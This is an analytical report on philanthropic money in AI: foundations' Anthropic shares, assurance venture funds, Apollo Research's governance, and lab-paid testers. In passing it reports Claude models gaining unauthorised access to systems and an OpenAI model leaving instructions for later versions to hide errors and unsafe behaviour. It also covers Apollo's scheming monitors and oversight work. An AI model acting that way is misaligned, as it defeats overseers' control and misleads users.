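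So far, the foundations' grants do not suggest that they have stopped supporting scrutiny of AI companies. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), the leaders of Ford and Omidyar defended the purchase and listed some of the watchdogs they support. Ford funds the Algorithmic Justice League, which pressed the IRS to stop making taxpayers use facial recognition to log in to their accounts. Omidyar funds Humane Intelligence, which works with companies on the safety of their products. Both foundations are members of the Humanity AI coalition (Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025)). In 2026, Omidyar said that despite President Trump's order against state AI rules, it would keep supporting advocates of technology regulation, which could well cost Anthropic money.

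A subtler conflict of interest arises when a foundation that owns Anthropic shares supports campaigns against Anthropic's rivals. Omidyar owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, when it helped petition California's attorney general about OpenAI. Its grants don't consistently favour Anthropic, since the antitrust cases it supported were against Google, a large investor in the company, but the shares still make its part in the OpenAI petition look less disinterested.

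The clearest public complaint is about journalism. In February 2026 *The Guardian* launched "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, with funding from Omidyar. The series did not at first mention Omidyar's Anthropic shares. *The Guardian* later added a disclosure, but did not give the size of the stake. Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* quotes two conservative watchdog groups, one of which called such failures to disclose a clear breach of journalistic ethics. *The Guardian* replied that the series was "fully and completely editorially independent" and that it keeps a strict firewall between its funders and its editors. Omidyar referred the reporters to its public guidance on funding journalism and to the newspaper's statement of independence.

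The critics were right that the disclosure came late, and this would have been easy to avoid because Omidyar had announced the purchase two years earlier. They did not identify an article that favoured Anthropic. The Daily Caller's report is also careless in places. For example, it says Omidyar Network was founded in 2024, though it had been investing for two decades by then.

The foundations told ImpactAlpha about a different risk, that their good name might contribute to "impact washing", in which a company uses socially minded investors to look better than it is. Hoffman made a similar argument about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. It applies more strongly here because Anthropic received no money from the purchase and could gain only the endorsement. The Observer article described Anthropic as "recognized for its commitment to transparency, accountability and safety", which is valuable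 publicity from the heads of two foundations that often criticise technology companies.

Each of the three said it was prepared to sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, but none said what would count as failure. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An investor could count the incidents as a failure or take the prompt report as evidence that Anthropic was living up to its values.

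Selling would also put little pressure on Anthropic. Somebody else would buy the shares, the company would lose no money, and 2.5 million shares out of nearly 17 billion are too few to affect the price. The foundations could do more damage by publicly explaining why they were selling, but they could criticise Anthropic just as publicly without ever having owned shares. A promise to sell would mean more if the foundations listed the events that would trigger a sale and committed the proceeds to a purpose such as independent testing.

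### Earlier and larger investors

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, invested when Anthropic needed the money, leading its first large round in 2021, which raised $124 million. NDTV Profit gives the company's valuation then as about $461 million, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. On either figure, the round bought about a fifth of the company or more. Dustin Moskovitz also took part in the 2021 round, and Tallinn invested again in the next one.

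Tallinn's money went to Anthropic itself and paid for staff and computing when the company had no product and few backers. He reportedly did not expect a profit and invested to support a lab that put safety first. It is therefore much easier to argue that his investment made a difference to Anthropic than that the foundations' purchase did. Whether his investment did good or harm depends on whether Anthropic has mainly made AI safer or mainly intensified the race between labs.

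Tallinn's exact stake is not public. Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper, quotes him saying that later funding rounds had diluted it considerably. His gain could still run to tens of billions of dollars, according to reports cited by NDTV Profit. That would be more than a hundred times the foundations' gain, with a correspondingly larger conflict of interest for the groups he funds, such as the ratings group SaferAI.

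Since the listing, even a very large holding has carried limited voting power. Amazon owns about 14.7% of Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns about 13.7%, but Amazon holds much of its stake in shares with no general voting rights. Any influence the two companies have comes mostly from the money and computing power they supply, neither of which a foundation can offer on that scale.

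### How far shareholders can steer AI companies

Ordinary institutional investors, such as pension funds, own far more of the technology industry than foundations do. For *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, as well as 60 interviews. It asked what investors could aim for, what they could do and what support they would need. It started from the view that people working on AI governance have so far mostly overlooked investors, and that investors could do more. Most participants work in stewardship, the part of an investment firm that votes on shares and talks to company boards, so they had a professional interest in concluding that stewardship matters. The study describes what investors might try, but does not measure whether they have changed how a lab behaves.

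Shareholder votes give some idea of the limits of investors' influence. In 2024 investors at several US companies proposed that boards report on the companies' use of AI. None of the proposals won a majority, though one at Netflix won 43.3% and one at Apple 37.5% (Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024)). A Morningstar analysis reported by IPE found average support of 30% for 15 AI proposals over two years, compared with 16% for other environmental and social proposals. That is enough support to worry a board, but most of these proposals only asked for a report. A proposal to give up a profitable product would probably get less support.

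Founder control makes such votes easier to ignore. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recalls that for years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The shareholders had identified a real risk to the company but could not make it act.

Many investors also lack the skills to press a lab on technical questions. Chris Jurgens, who leads Omidyar's work on responsible technology investing, says in PRI's *The Responsibility of Investing* that their interest in the subject is growing much faster than their capacity. He cites a 2026 survey in which only 14% of venture capitalists rated their ability to handle AI risk as good.

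Jurgens thinks investors have focused too much on AI developers and too little on the companies that use AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could restrain frontier labs, points out that the largest funds own part of nearly every big company, including the banks, insurers and manufacturers now using AI to make decisions about credit and hiring. Most of those companies don't have a founder who holds 50.1% of the votes and can outvote all the other shareholders.

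Kubzansky mainly asked Anthropic for employers to consult workers before bringing in AI. Anthropic can only recommend this to its customers, but employers can do it themselves, and a foundation with a diversified endowment probably already owns shares in many of them.

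## Venture funds for AI safety and assurance companies

Several philanthropic funders have started or joined venture funds, which pool money from backers, called limited partners, so that a manager can buy shares in young companies. Some of these funds concentrate on AI assurance, including deepfake detection. The funds make small investments, such as buying a few per cent of a ten-person testing company. A stake like that might give a funder more influence than a tiny stake in a large AI company. Three foundations hold a tiny stake in Anthropic, for example, and have little say over how it behaves.

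### Mozilla Ventures

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, announced Mozilla Ventures in November 2022. The foundation provided the fund's initial $35 million, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla is offering $35 million to ‘responsible’ startups*. The first three investments were in a company that protects patient data, an app for people facing online harassment and a password manager, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Mozilla launches first-of-its-kind venture fund to fuel responsible tech companies, products* (2022). ImpactAlpha reports that the fund has now made about 55 investments. If the $35 million paid for all of them, the average was at most about $640,000, or roughly an eighth of the median AI funding round in 2025.

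Assurance is only part of the fund's portfolio, which also includes open-source AI developers and a private messaging app. *Backing bold ideas*, an article by Nanabhay, the fund's managing director, names Credo AI, Fiddler AI and Holistic AI as its investments in AI governance, and Armilla AI as a pioneer of AI insurance.

Mozilla wants information and contacts from the fund as well as profit. Its strategy for 2026–28 describes the fund as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners, and as a way to build a community of like-minded founders (Mozilla, 2025). The fund is also meant to replenish Mozilla's reserves over 10 to 12 years. That is about the normal life of a venture fund, so nobody can judge the financial results of the 2022 fund until the early 2030s.

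It is unclear whether Mozilla accepts below-market returns. Nanabhay contrasts the fund with Silicon Valley investors who try to maximise profit, and one of Mozilla's leaders told TIME that it wanted "good returns" without looking for "huge multiples". But a few enormous successes usually produce most of the profit in venture capital, so a fund that avoids companies that could become one may give up a lot of profit, even if each of its investments looks sensible.

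Mozilla gets some influence over the companies it funds. It assesses each one against the Mozilla Manifesto, its statement of principles for the internet, and signs side letters with founders. The three foundations that bought Anthropic shares had no such letter. A start-up raising its first money probably has more reason to sign one than a company that already has many willing investors. But Mozilla's published targets for 2028 cover AI products, community growth and revenue, and none measures whether the companies in the fund have made AI safer.

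The fund is small compared with Mozilla's reserves and its philanthropic spending. Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves, 40 times the size of the fund, and has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020. Those programmes include fellowships, computer science education and a public collection of voice recordings as well as advocacy.

In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation laid off 30% of its staff of about 120. Its executive director confirmed that the advocacy division was "no longer a part of our structure", according to Silicon UK's *Mozilla Foundation Confirms Layoffs, Eliminates Advocacy Division*. A spokesperson said in Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the foundation's work. Mozilla still lists advocacy among the foundation team's jobs, and it has joined Humanity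 AI, the $500 million coalition. In September 2025 the Ford Foundation gave Mozilla $3 million for fellowships for technologists who work with civil society groups, according to its *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program*.

Mozilla started the venture fund two years before the layoffs, so nothing suggests that the fund took the advocates' budget. But both decisions fit the same change of direction. According to the 2025 strategy, much of the foundation's work has focused on the downsides of technology, and resources should move towards building AI that serves the public.

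### Project Alexandria

Mike Kubzansky, who coordinated the Anthropic purchase, wanted to combine investment and policy work in one organisation. He developed the idea at Omidyar Network under the code name Project Alexandria. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* describes a fund that would invest in AI infrastructure, assurance and alignment, with a policy arm to represent investors in debates about regulation. In Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*, Omidyar's Chris Jurgens argues that impact investors should treat assurance as its own field, as they do health or climate.

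Investment and policy work could help each other. Rules that require audits bring customers to auditing companies, and legislators who would ignore a charity might listen to investors. "We come from markets," Jurgens told ImpactAlpha, describing the group as "pro-AI and pro-innovation" but in favour of sensible rules.

The same arrangement gives the fund a financial stake in its policy advice. A fund that owns auditing companies would profit from any rule that requires audits, even one that a superficial audit would satisfy. A policy group funded by grants has no such stake. The fund could reduce the problem by publishing its holdings alongside its policy positions, so that legislators could see which proposals would make it money.

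The policy arm also restricts how US foundations can invest. A program-related investment can't have influencing legislation as a purpose, so a foundation that wanted its stake to count towards its payout would have to ensure that none of the money was used for lobbying. It could invest from its endowment more freely.

Public accounts of the fund's launch do not give its current name, size or backers. In March 2026 Omidyar Network (2026) announced that Kubzansky was leaving to lead "a new entity" for AI investment and would give details in the coming months. That spring ImpactAlpha reported that the fund "had been" code-named Project Alexandria, but did not give a new name. It had earlier reported that Kubzansky was recruiting other limited partners, without naming them or giving a target for size or returns.

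Kubzansky was used to combining investments and grants at Omidyar. Since it began, Omidyar has invested $650 million directly in companies, put money into 24 funds and made more than $1 billion in grants, according to RFK Human Rights' *Mike Kubzansky*. The direct investments are about a third of the $1.9 billion it has committed in total.

### Juniper, Macroscopic and ex/ante

Ex/ante has the best-documented backers of the smaller funds. Zoe Weinberg started it inside Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and made it independent in 2023. It raised $33 million for its first fund from backers including Schmidt, the Ford Foundation and the venture firm Union Square Ventures. ImpactAlpha also lists the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon, and Cendana Capital, which invests in other venture funds. Weinberg backs companies whose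 tools give people more control over their data and privacy, and argues that they could become the next generation of leading companies. Ex/ante is probably seeking ordinary venture returns, given that argument and its backers, although ImpactAlpha does not give a target.

One of ex/ante's companies is Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes. In an Observer article, the leaders of Ford and Omidyar cite it as an example of the public-interest venture capital that Ford supports. Ford also helped ex/ante build a library of privacy agreements, terms of service and other ethical policies that start-ups can adopt. Ford's money probably made more difference to the library than to the fund, because commercial investors were willing to back the fund but have little reason to pay for documents that any start-up can use.

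Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, invests its own money in companies in the fields where it makes grants. Because it has no outside investors, it can accept a low return more easily than a fund with commercial backers can. But it may still seek higher returns, since any profit could pay for more grants.

Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, has made more than a dozen early investments in companies that try to make AI "secure and beneficial for humanity". Its interests are closer to AI safety than Mozilla's, and include systems that audit data and models or verify people's identities online. ImpactAlpha does not identify Juniper's backers or report what return the firm expects. Juniper and Macroscopic both invested in Apollo Research when Apollo became a company.

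### Apollo Research and Elicit

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't want. It started in May 2023, and donors funded its early work. Open Philanthropy describes one of its grants in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity whose legal status it had operated under, and becoming a public benefit corporation.

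Apollo called the change the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks. Manifund reports that both Apollo and Elicit gave the ability to grow as their reason. Apollo raised a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, to develop its products (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors offered more money than it wanted to take. Juniper, Macroscopic and SAIF also invested. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator (Maginative, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*), runs SAIF, which funds "safe AI" start-ups.

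When Apollo became a public benefit corporation, it hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property and paid the nonprofit the fair market price, according to Luthien, another AI safety group that made the same change. Without that payment, Apollo's new investors would have received donor-funded methods for free. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had to rely on two attorneys general to protect its share of the business.

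Apollo also reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors" independent of the company. The board had three seats when Apollo made the change, so the one mission director could be outvoted two to one. On a six-seat board, mission directors would have two votes. Unless they also have a veto, they can argue against a bad decision and make it public, but they can't stop it on their own.

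Luthien has relied more on its founders. Their shares carry seven votes each, so if other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. Luthien's charter also lets an outside guardian choose a director, but the company has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Apollo's arrangement gives outsiders influence sooner than Luthien's, which protects better against investors but hardly at all against the founders.

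Apollo Research has continued to publish since becoming a company. In September 2026 it released principles for testing inside AI labs and argued that labs should allow such testing. It has opened an office in San Francisco, and in May it was hiring for both scheming research and its monitoring work. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. Readers can't tell from the published work whether Apollo now keeps more of its findings private, which is the more likely drawback of having customers.

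Elicit is a less useful guide for funders of model testing. Manifund lists Elicit's research assistant among products that help people think and do research, separately from companies that sell safety services to labs. Users can judge whether it finds the right papers, and Elicit doesn't have to report faults in a lab's model while depending on that lab's goodwill. Manifund's account of the change gives no figures for Elicit's later revenue or investment.

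### Customers, revenue and ordinary investors

Parts of the assurance market now attract plenty of commercial money. Irregular (2025), Alice (2026) and WitnessAI (2026) issued press releases announcing large funding rounds within a year of each other.

| Company | What it sells | Round | Lead investors | Revenue it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Tests of models' hacking abilities and defences | $80m, September 2025 | Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures | Millions of dollars a year |
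| WitnessAI | Monitoring and control of AI used by businesses | $58m, January 2026 | Sound Ventures | Growth of over 500% in 12 months, no total |
| Alice | Attacks on models to find weaknesses, and filters for models in use | $140m, August 2026 | Apax Digital Funds | Nearly $100m a year |

The three raised $278 million, about four times the combined $68 million that Mozilla Ventures and ex/ante started with. They also have important customers. Alice works with eight of the ten leading AI labs, and OpenAI has cited Irregular's tests in its reports on new models. But Alice's revenue overstates the market for AI testing, because the company also tracks fraud and extremism for online platforms such as TikTok and Amazon.

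These rounds make it hard to argue that assurance as a whole needs philanthropic capital. Mozilla Ventures often invests alongside ordinary venture firms. For example, it joined a $9 million round led by Abstract Ventures and BoxGroup, according to an announcement excerpted on the same page as Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler raises 30M Series C to power the control plane*. Without Mozilla, the lead investors could probably have found Mozilla's share of the money elsewhere.

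Apollo's round was oversubscribed, so an extra dollar from any one investor probably did not increase the total raised either. Who invested may still have mattered, because Apollo wanted backers who supported its mission, and a less sympathetic group might have objected to the mission seats. If so, Juniper and Macroscopic improved the company's terms without adding much to its capital. Open Philanthropy's early grant is more likely to have provided money Apollo would not otherwise have raised, since Apollo was then new and had little to show investors.

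The commercial rounds have mostly gone to companies that address harms their customers already notice, such as hacking, leaked data and embarrassing outputs. Investors have shown less interest in tests for dangers that a lab's customers might never see. The British government evidently thinks some gaps remain, as it has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods (OECD, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026).

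Some founders complain about the kind of money on offer as well as the amount. At an online event that Mozilla Ventures described, Susan Bratton said a safe, auditable platform takes longer to build than the five to seven years investors usually allow, and asked for "longer money". Astrid Scholz wanted more financing that companies repay from revenue, so that they could stick to their missions. A foundation could offer either on terms that a venture firm wouldn't match, but not by buying ordinary shares in a popular funding round.

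A fund can also make money from an outcome that defeats its purpose. Suppose a frontier lab bought the company that tests its models. The investors might earn an excellent return, and the lab might become safer, but everyone else would lose an independent tester. A foundation that wants to prevent this needs to secure a right to block the sale before it invests.

### When a lab pays its own tester

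A company that tests frontier models usually depends on the labs both as customers and as the only source of access to the models. This creates the same conflict of interest that auditors face, since a tester that reports a serious fault may lose its next contract to a more lenient competitor. The lab can also often decide which model the company tests, for how long, and how much it may publish.

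The companies' own publicity shows how close they are to AI developers. Alice advertises that Anthropic, Google and Cohere trust it. Irregular works "side by side" with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has written a paper with Anthropic on protecting its models. Such closeness is natural for a security consultant, whose client wants to find and fix faults, but awkward for an auditor whose report is supposed to reassure the public. Nothing in either press release suggests that the tests were lenient, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they were.

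Apollo proposes placing testers inside the lab. It argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Testers would have the same access as employees, check specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this proposal, but its argument about timing is sound because a fault that appears during training can do harm before anyone outside the lab sees the model.

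Apollo has announced a pilot of this approach at OpenAI. Six Apollo specialists will look for signs that models undermine their own training or weaken the controls on future versions. OpenAI had already found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, during training, left instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and The Geek's Russian-language article *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* describe the terms of OpenAI's pilot with Apollo. The pilot will last four months and produce two public reports. Apollo will see relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI can't suppress a conclusion just because it is unfavourable, which addresses the most obvious way a client could control an audit.

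OpenAI keeps other kinds of control, though. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Both sides agree in advance on the claims, models and periods to examine. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and limit the evidence Apollo publishes. Readers could therefore receive a conclusion, whether alarming or reassuring, with too little evidence to check it. Apollo has much less access than an employee would, and UA.News reports that Apollo calls the pilot a first step. Neither article says who is paying for it.

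OpenAI has made similar agreements with three other testing organisations, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. If the four organisations' work overlaps, that could discourage lenient testing, because a stricter tester might contradict a lenient one. They would not check each other in this way if each examined a different question.

Another remedy is to pool the money, so that no tester depends on a single lab's approval. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, lists 11 projects that received a little over $5 million in total. One is Apollo's project to build monitors that detect scheming without access to a model's inner workings. Pooling weakens the link between a tester's findings and its next payment. But these grants, which average less than half a million dollars each, pay for research, not assessments of particular labs.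 Such assessments would require someone independent of the labs to choose the models and assign the testers.

Testers can also sell to companies other than AI labs. WitnessAI's customers include airlines, carmakers and financial firms, which use AI made by others and have good reason to want its faults found. Insurers have an even clearer incentive, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But these buyers care mainly about their own losses, and they can't make a lab open its unreleased models to inspection.

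A foundation that owns shares in a testing company takes on a version of the conflict itself, since its shares are worth more if the company keeps its contracts. The problem is worse if the foundation also owns shares in the lab. Grants can pay for tests that a lab would rather not buy, and some donors already fund them. Apollo now has investors for its products and donors for some of its research. This could give it the advantages of both kinds of funding, but only if the donors pay for work that might annoy its customers and Apollo is willing to publish it.

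## Paying for AI products where markets do not reach

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years to bring AI to people whom companies have little commercial reason to serve. Health care and education will each get 40%, farming 10%, and digital groundwork such as language data the remaining 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). The Gates Foundation mainly wants more people to have AI, while the foundations that bought Anthropic shares hoped to influence how a company builds it. Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* describes the Gates Foundation as focused less on safeguards than on spreading what Bill Gates considers the technology's benefits.

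Gates makes a market-failure argument in the foundation's annual report on global development, quoted in The Straits Times' *Gates Foundation to spend $1.27 billion to expand AI access*. He wrote that companies, if left alone, will build the best tools first for those most able to pay. Those people may not be the ones who would benefit most.

Gates also wants AI development to slow down, so there is more time to make sure it does more good than harm. Wanting existing tools to spread quickly is consistent with wanting new ones to arrive slowly. But buying tools for clinics does nothing to slow development, which would take the kind of governance work that the pledge largely leaves to others.

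The Gates pledge comes to about $500 million a year, nearly as much as the $566 million that all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety and governance in 2025. It is only about 6% of the Gates Foundation's 2026 budget, which is $9 billion according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates CEO* (2026). The pledge weakens the complaint of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI for social purposes, that nonprofits building AI tools face a "critical funding gap." The foundation made that complaint when other funders were announcing money for governance and ethics.

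### What the Gates Foundation is buying

The foundation made large agreements with three AI companies in 2026. The amounts below come from Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026) and include the companies' contributions. It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will go into these deals.

| Partner | Size | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50m | Support 1,000 African clinics and communities by 2028 |
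| Google | $100m | Reach 200 million small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia |
| Anthropic | $200m over four years | Improve health, education, medical research and incomes |

The OpenAI programme has about $50,000 for each clinic or community, and the Google programme has 50 cents for each farmer. Fifty cents could be enough only if serving one more farmer costs almost nothing, which may be true of software. The Indian state of Maharashtra runs MahaVISTAAR, a free service that answers farmers' questions about crops, pests and weather in their own language. It costs the government less than 18 US cents per farmer. At 18 cents each, serving 200 million farmers would cost $36 million.

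That figure also points to governments as possible customers, since they may be able to pay for advice when farmers can't. A foundation would then need to pay only for developing the service and showing that it works. A few years of philanthropic money could have a lasting effect if governments cover the running costs, but otherwise the service will probably close when the foundation stops funding it.

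Language data is the part of the pledge that companies are least likely to have paid for. Nobody can charge much for a collection of Yoruba speech that anyone may copy, so companies have little reason to record one. The foundation is putting about $100 million into such collections. AI companies will use the free data to improve products they sell, so the foundation is covering some of their research costs. But Yoruba speakers benefit too, and they can use whichever company's product works best.

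The foundation's published breakdown is by subject and does not separate grants from investments. Besides providing money, the foundation introduces AI companies to health and farming ministries, with which it has spent decades building relationships. A company would normally have to pay a large sales force for that access. Observer points out that these introductions give a few companies an early say in which tools, datasets and standards are adopted.

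### NextLadder's grants and investments

NextLadder Ventures applies a similar idea to poor Americans. In July 2025 its founders promised more than $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers, social workers and others with heavy caseloads, according to *Funders Commit $1 Billion Toward Developing AI Tools for Frontline Workers* (2025), an Associated Press article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The founders are the Gates Foundation, former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer's Ballmer Group, Charles Koch's Stand Together, the Valhalla Foundation and hedge fund founder John Overdeck. They declined to say how much each was giving.

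The founders also had not decided whether NextLadder would be a nonprofit or a company. Fundable's *NextLadder Ventures*, an entry in a database of investors, calls it a "nonprofit venture capital firm", but NextLadder's own announcements call it a fund or a venture without stating its legal form. The founders said that any returns would pay for new projects. If NextLadder is a charity, the law requires it to keep its profits in charitable use. If it is a company, whether the profits stay in charitable use depends on its governing documents and its board, which consists of the funders' representatives and three independent members.

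Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility and Access to Opportunity* (2025) lists three kinds of funding, without saying how much of each NextLadder will provide:

- Grants, mainly useful to nonprofits.
- Equity, meaning shares in companies.
- Revenue-based financing, in which a company repays an agreed total out of its sales.

With revenue-based financing, a company might take $500,000 and agree to pay 5% of its revenue until it has paid $650,000. With steady sales of $2 million a year, it would pay $100,000 a year and finish in six and a half years. This suits a slow-growing business that sells to county governments, because its backers can get their money back without a sale of the company.

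NextLadder has invested $1 million each in SaverLife, a nonprofit that is expanding an AI guide to personal finance, and Rasa Legal, a company that helps people clear their criminal records (Rasa Legal, 2026). SaverLife calls the money it received an "investment", though a nonprofit has no shares to offer. NextLadder also works with the DRK Foundation, which offers each organisation it selects $300,000, as equity for a company or a grant for a nonprofit (DRK Foundation, *The DRK NLV Navigation Technology Initiative*). DRK adds up to $500,000 of in-kind help, including a senior employee who serves on the organisation's board. Three foundations paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares and got no board seat, so small organisations offer a funder more influence for its money.

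SaverLife was less likely than Rasa to get the same money from someone else. NextLadder supplied a fifth of Rasa's $5 million funding round, and the other investors might have covered that share. Jim Fruchterman, the founder of the nonprofit Tech Matters, told the Associated Press that he expects NextLadder to fund mostly nonprofits if it wants to reach the poorest people. If it does fund mostly nonprofits, its returns will be small and it will operate much like an ordinary grantmaker.

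The plan has already changed. In May 2026 NextLadder Ventures (2026) said it would deploy the $1 billion over seven years, which raises the average from about $67 million a year to about $143 million. It aims to achieve its goal by 2040. Young companies often take ten years or more to pay their investors back, so much of the money NextLadder invests near the end of the seven years may return too late to reinvest. Its first investment areas are financial health, finding work and access to benefits. It is still exploring others, including legal aid and the justice system, which were prominent at the launch.

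Stand Together's chief executive, Brian Hooks, told the Associated Press that tools which don't work for frontline workers won't succeed. By this argument, customers quickly tell a company whether its product is good. But a parole officer and a person on parole can want different things. Software that closes cases faster will please the officer, but if it wrongly flags someone as having broken the rules, that person suffers and has no say in whether the office renews the software contract.

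### Computing power, electricity and capital in Africa

Stafford Masie, a South African investor, argues that governments worry too much about rules for AI and too little about whether anyone can build it. Masie criticised South Africa's draft AI policy in an open letter published by TechCentral in April 2026. Masie had backed five AI start-ups; two made successful exits and three failed. Masie wrote that such companies fail because of a shortage of affordable computing power, unreliable electricity, scarce venture capital and unhelpful regulation, not "a lack of ethics frameworks or governance committees".

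The draft policy proposed seven new public bodies, including an ethics board, a regulator and a safety institute. According to Masie, the government had committed no public money to computing infrastructure and had specified no tax breaks or matching funds. Founders Masie knew had moved to the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Rwanda, where they were offered computing credits and investment. Masie wants one small AI office instead of the seven bodies, subsidised computing for start-ups and universities, and tax credits for research.

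The argument about capital and computing is plausible, and similar funds elsewhere receive far more applications than they can fund. In the United States, more than 800 organisations applied for 16 grants of $250,000 from an AI fund run by the GitLab Foundation (2026). The others may not all have deserved funding, but a funder with that many applicants could probably find more good projects if it had more to spend.

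Electricity is a less convincing explanation for what holds start-ups back now. Masie reports that South Africa had gone more than 300 days without planned power cuts and was generating more electricity than it could use. Masie wants the government to reserve some of the surplus for data centres, and discloses investments in energy infrastructure for them. The letter is informed, and Masie has lost money on African start-ups, but would also gain if the government took the advice.

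Three failures are too few to establish why African AI companies fail. Even if Masie is right about the cause, it doesn't follow that rules matter less. The lack of an ethics framework would rarely cause a company to fail, because such frameworks mostly protect people outside the company. A lender whose software unfairly rejects women, for example, could do very well. To learn whether a country needs rules, one would have to ask the people the products affect as well as the founders.

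Masie accepts that governance can come "in parallel" with infrastructure, and praises the draft's plans for local data and African languages. The disagreement is therefore partly about order and cost. Seven institutions are a lot for a small industry, but one of them was an AI ombudsperson, who could presumably take complaints about products, and another was an insurance fund. If a single office replaces all seven without keeping those functions, people harmed by AI will have fewer places to seek help.

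Foundations can remove only some of the obstacles on Masie's list. They can buy shares in a start-up, pay for computing time or guarantee a loan, but they can't rebuild an electricity grid. Spread across several continents, $1 billion would not pay for much infrastructure; Kenya alone has announced an AI investment plan of that size.

### Basic needs and protection from harm

Critics of the Gates Foundation's enthusiasm for AI worry about what AI will displace. Aid budgets have fallen sharply, and the foundation projected that 2025 would be the first year this century in which child deaths rose. Suzy Madigan of the charity Care International UK told the Associated Press that aid organisations were rushing to explore whether AI could fill the gaps left by funding cuts. A better diagnosis does little good in a clinic with no medicines, and the software also needs electricity and nurses' time,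 which are already short there.

Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said that savings from AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The foundation's AI spending is 6% of its budget, which is too small to have displaced most of its other work. However, Gates has promised that "all of our work" will take full advantage of AI, so the $1 billion pledge may understate how much staff time and money AI will take up.

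The relevant comparison here also differs from the one facing a funder of AI safety. If the Gates Foundation did not spend $200 million a year on AI for health, it could buy more vaccines, which have decades of evidence behind them, so the foundation's g in the earlier formula is high. An AI tool for clinics has to do more good than a proven health programme. Some of the AI spending might meet that standard by improving the other programmes. Spending on AI to find new vaccines, for example, could eventually save more lives than buying existing ones, though the chance of success is much harder to estimate.

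The other reply is that people need protection from bad products. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance, answered an essay in which Gates asked for a credible plan to slow AI down. She suggested charging companies "a fortune" if their products are not governable, maintainable and safe to use, and remarked that someone who cared about inequality would mention redistribution. The post is a list of quick reactions, but its point about liability is serious. A patient misdiagnosed by a free AI tool can't take their business elsewhere, because they bought nothing. They can only complain or sue, and both depend on law that somebody has to write and enforce.

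Research on harm can also protect people before the law does. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, whose funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, studied racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Their findings persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back from the technology in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. Foundations that fund this kind of work tend to have no ties to the technology industry, also according to the article. The Gates Foundation's and Ballmer Group's money came from Microsoft. Nothing shows that this explains their choices, but if funders with a technology background mostly pay for products, other foundations will have to pay for most of the scrutiny.

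### Products that run on Claude

The Gates Foundation and Anthropic announced their $200 million programme in May 2026. Health is the largest part. Anthropic says researchers will use its Claude models to screen possible vaccines and treatments for polio, pre-eclampsia and HPV. HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, kills about 350,000 people a year, 90% of them in poorer countries. The programme will also make disease forecasts easier for health workers to use, help ministries plan staffing and supplies, and develop teaching apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India.

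The foundation provides only half of the $200 million, through grants, programme design and expertise. Anthropic's half consists of staff time and credits for using Claude, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education*. A credit is worth its full price to a user who would otherwise have bought it, but it may cost Anthropic much less to provide. The programme therefore has considerably less than $200 million in cash for expenses that credits can't cover, such as a clinic nurse's wages.

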